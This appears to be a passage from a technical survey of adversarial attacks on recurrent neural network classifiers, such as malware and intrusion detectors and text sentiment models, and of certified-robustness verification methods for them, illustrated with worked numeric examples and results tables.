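Zhan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach*, try to remove an attacker's insertions before classification. They use unaltered programs to learn short series of calls, such as "open, read, close", that help separate malware from benign software. The detector then keeps only calls that belong to one of these series, even if other calls interrupt the series.

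Suppose the known units are D–C–H, B–G–A and D–F. In the sequence D, E, B, G, E, C, H, A, the first two units are complete, so the detector keeps D, B, G, C, H, A and discards both Es. A transformer then classifies the remaining sequence.

Zhan and colleagues inserted artificial benign fragments at random positions in Android call sequences. At an insertion rate of 40 per cent, the F1 score of their detector, which combines a filter with a transformer, fell from 0.983 to 0.923, while that of an ordinary LSTM fell from 0.987 to 0.753. Part of this difference comes from the transformer. Adding the same filter to the LSTM raised its score under attack to 0.870, which is the better measure of how much filtering helps a recurrent model.

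The filter also caused more false alarms. With 5 per cent insertions, the share of the LSTM's alarms that were wrong rose from 0.7 to 6.4 per cent, and its F1 score did not improve. A simpler detector that counted important calls and ignored their order scored 0.911 with 40 per cent insertions, close to the full system's 0.923.

The attacker in this test did not know about the filter or adapt to it. Someone who knew the list of units could insert calls that complete benign units. In the example, adding an F after D completes D–F, so the filter keeps the insertion. Zhan and colleagues therefore show that the filter resists irrelevant insertions, but not that it resists an attacker who targets it.

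### Hidden gradients and secret designs

Some defences make the gradient useless without making the classifier more robust. Suppose the one-unit network from earlier outputs only whether its last state is positive. The derivative of this output is zero almost everywhere, so the fast gradient sign method has no direction to follow. But changing the input from 0.2, −0.1, 0.3 to 0, −0.3, 0.1, which fooled the original network, still flips the output.

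An attacker can find this change without the target's own gradient by training a smooth substitute on the network's outputs. If the substitute learns that higher inputs make "positive" more likely, its gradient shows that lowering them makes that output less likely. Rosenberg and colleagues' earlier attack on malware detectors used a GRU substitute to evade a random forest almost every time, even though a random forest has no useful gradient.

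Keeping the architecture secret can make an attacker choose a worse substitute, though in Yuan and colleagues' text experiments this mattered much more for one attack than for the other. The adversarial sequences still exist, and an attacker who can query the target can correct a bad guess about its architecture.

### Passing bounds through a recurrent step

Verification tries to prove that a network assigns the same class to an input x after every change within a budget ε. If the proof succeeds, no attacker can change the class within that budget, whatever they know about the network. Finding the smallest harmful change exactly is rarely feasible, so practical methods calculate a range that is certain to contain every output these changes could produce. If this range is too wide, the proof fails even if the network is robust.

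The simplest method, interval bound propagation, passes a lower and an upper limit through each operation. Take the one-unit network with w = 0.5, u = 1 and b = 0, the input 0.2, −0.1, 0.3, and changes of up to 0.1 per step:

- The first input lies between 0.1 and 0.3, so h(1) lies between 0.100 and 0.291.
- The second input lies between −0.2 and 0. Adding half of h(1) and applying tanh puts h(2) between −0.149 and 0.145.
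- The third input lies between 0.2 and 0.4, so h(3) lies between 0.125 and 0.440.

The last state is always positive, which proves that no such change can alter the class. The proof works up to a budget of about 0.17, where lowering all three inputs by that much flips the class. The bounds are exact here because both weights are positive, so one attack can push every state to its lower limit at once.

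With several hidden units, intervals lose information about how the units vary together. Suppose each step rotates a pair of hidden values by 45 degrees, replacing (a, b) with ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2). Rotation does not enlarge the set of possible states. But separate intervals for a and b can only describe an upright box, which must be √2 times as wide to contain the rotated one. This widening repeats at every step, so after 20 steps the calculated intervals are 1,024 times too wide. The tanh function would limit the widths in a real RNN, but by then the bounds might be too wide to rule anything out.

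*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) reduces this loss by expressing each bound as a linear formula in the inputs. It encloses the curved activation function between two straight lines. For example, when y is between 0 and 1, tanh(y) lies above 0.76y and below y. Starting from the output, the method replaces each state with one of its lines, which gives a formula containing the previous state, and repeats this step back to the first input. For an upper bound, it uses the upper line if the state's coefficient is positive and the lower line if it is negative. The verifier then looks for the largest ε at which the lower bound on the correct class's score is at least as high as the upper bound on every other class's score.

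### Why LSTM gates are hard to bound

An LSTM multiplies gates by other quantities. For example, its hidden state is σ(v) tanh(z), where σ(v) = 1/(1 + e^−v) is the output gate and z is the memory cell. Interval propagation can bound a product by checking the four combinations of the factors' extreme values. If the gate is between 0.4 and 0.6 and the other factor is between −0.2 and 0.5, the product is between −0.12 and 0.3. But both factors depend on the same earlier inputs, so these extremes may never occur together.

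A linear bound now has to be a plane above or below a curved surface, and a plane fits this surface poorly. Suppose v and z both range from −2 to 2. The surface has these heights at the corners:

| | z = −2 | z = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| v = −2 | −0.115 | 0.115 |
| v = 2 | −0.849 | 0.849 |

On any plane, the heights at one pair of opposite corners have the same sum as the heights at the other pair. If a plane lies above the surface, its heights must sum to at least 0.849 − 0.115 = 0.734 on one diagonal, and therefore on the other. The surface's heights on that other diagonal sum to −0.734, so the plane must be too high by an average of at least 0.73 at those two corners. If v and z range only from −0.2 to 0.2, the same calculation gives a minimum average gap of 0.02.

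The gap therefore depends strongly on how wide the ranges are. Loose bounds at one step give wider ranges at the next, where the planes fit even worse. As a result, the bounds tend to get looser as the sequence gets longer, even when the verifier uses linear formulas instead of intervals.

### From POPQORN to the truncated prism

Ko and colleagues describe *POPQORN* as the first method to give guarantees for RNNs, including LSTMs and GRUs. It finds its planes by gradient descent, which is slow. On 16 graphics cards, it took about four hours to process 1,000 inputs for LSTMs with four steps, and a day for LSTMs with 14.

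*Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) encloses the curves more tightly by using tangents for the sigmoid and tanh and treating different cases of the products separately. Prover, also from 2021, uses linear programming to place each bounding plane. It minimises the distance between the plane and the surface at sampled points, then shifts the plane if it crosses the surface anywhere. *RNN-Guard* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2023) focuses on attackers who change every step of the input instead of one.

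Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, choose the upper and lower planes together. The two planes and the four sides of the range enclose a rectangular prism with slanted ends. Its volume is the area of the base multiplied by the distance between the planes at the centre, so a smaller distance means a tighter enclosure. Since tilting a plane about its centre doesn't change the volume, they add a penalty for tilt, which also keeps the surface area small. Their verifier, DeepPrism, solves one linear program where Prover solves two.

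They tested it on LSTMs that read images of handwritten digits in four or seven pieces. The table gives the percentage of images certified when each pixel could change by 0.012.

| Steps | Units per layer | Layers | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 40 | 45 | 83 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 25 | 49 | 68 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 53 | 81 | 88 |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 62 | 86 | 93 |
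| 7 | 32 | 1 | 7 | 14 | 53 |

Increasing the number of steps from four to seven reduced DeepPrism's rate by 30 points, but adding units raised the rate for all three methods in these tests.

Verifiers can tighten the bounds further by splitting the range of v and z into smaller regions and combining the planes from each. For the two-layer network and a budget of 0.020, the verifier certified 18 per cent of images with two triangular regions and 64 per cent with 16 rectangular ones, which took just under three times as long. With splitting, DeepPrism was only slightly better than Prover.

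DeepPrism's advantage over Prover was small on speech. For short spoken commands, it certified 46 per cent of recordings at a budget of −100 dB, compared with Prover's 44, and both certified 3 per cent at −80 dB. For spoken digits at −80 dB, DeepPrism certified 72 per cent and Prover 70. On film reviews, DeepPrism certified 84 per cent and Prover 77 at the smallest budget, 0.05, but only 12 and 10 per cent at 0.13. The first five RNN-Guard figures for film reviews are identical to those for spoken digits, so one set may be a copying error.

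These budgets are much smaller than those of successful attacks. In the smaller of their two attacks on a digit-reading RNN, Deka and colleagues changed pixels by 0.05, about four times the budget in the table. Carlini and Wagner's changes to speech averaged −31 dB, which is about 280 times the amplitude of a −80 dB change if both papers measure decibels the same way.

### Guarantees for word substitutions

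Jia and colleagues applied interval bounds to text. For each word, they computed the smallest axis-aligned box containing the embeddings of all permitted replacements. Passing these boxes through the network covers every combination of replacements at once. The boxes also contain points that do not correspond to words, so the network learns a transformation of the embeddings that makes the boxes tighter.

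Training minimises a mixture of the ordinary loss and the upper bound on the worst-case loss. The boxes start small and grow to full size during training. Using full-size boxes from the start reduced the LSTM's certified accuracy on development reviews from 62.5 to 43.7 per cent.

Their main test used film reviews and a bidirectional LSTM with mean pooling. The model's accuracy under the worst permitted rewording is at least the certified figure and at most its accuracy under the genetic attack.

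| Training of the LSTM | Accuracy under genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| With randomly reworded copies | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| On the interval bounds | 64.7% | 63.0% |

For the LSTM trained on the bounds, accuracy under attack is only slightly higher than certified accuracy, so a better attack could reduce it very little. A convolutional network did better, with 74.2 per cent certified accuracy. Jia and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's bounds are looser because its calculations form longer chains.

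Training for the guarantee made each pass through the data take two to four times as long and lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89 to 81 per cent. Certifying 1,000 reviews for that network took five seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours.

The proof covers only the listed replacements, which come from the same embedding neighbours that Alzantot and colleagues used. Chiang and Lee found that many such neighbours are not synonyms, so the guarantee can require the same label for texts with different meanings. The guarantee also excludes insertions and deletions. *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (Zhang, 2021) extends certification to other edits, such as duplicated words, by letting the defender specify the permitted changes as a small program.

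### How far certified models are from deployed size

The networks in Lin and colleagues' image tests had four to seven steps and at most 128 units per layer. Rosenberg and colleagues' malware detector also has 128 units, but each window has 140 steps, and a typical program fills about 700 windows. Hartl and colleagues' intrusion detector has three layers of 512 units and reads flows of any length. The detectors therefore differ from the image networks mainly in sequence length, and the bounds worsen fastest as that length grows.

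Jia and colleagues certified an LSTM on reviews that can be hundreds of words long, but only after training it for that purpose. In another test, their LSTM had to remember the first word of a sequence and compare it with the last while an attacker replaced everything in between. They certified it on all 1,000 test sequences, none longer than ten words. The need for long-term memory does not in itself rule out a proof of robustness, but it is unclear how far this result extends.

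Depth causes a similar problem in feed-forward models. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that interval bounds become too loose to use on the transformer BERT because they grow exponentially with the number of layers.

Small detectors are closer to what verification can handle. Alemayehu and colleagues' GRU for industrial networks reads 16 records at a time, only two more steps than the longest LSTMs in *POPQORN*'s timing tests. But a useful certificate for such a detector would have to cover what an intruder can do, such as delaying packets or inserting extra records. A certificate that only limits how much each number can change does not cover inserted records.
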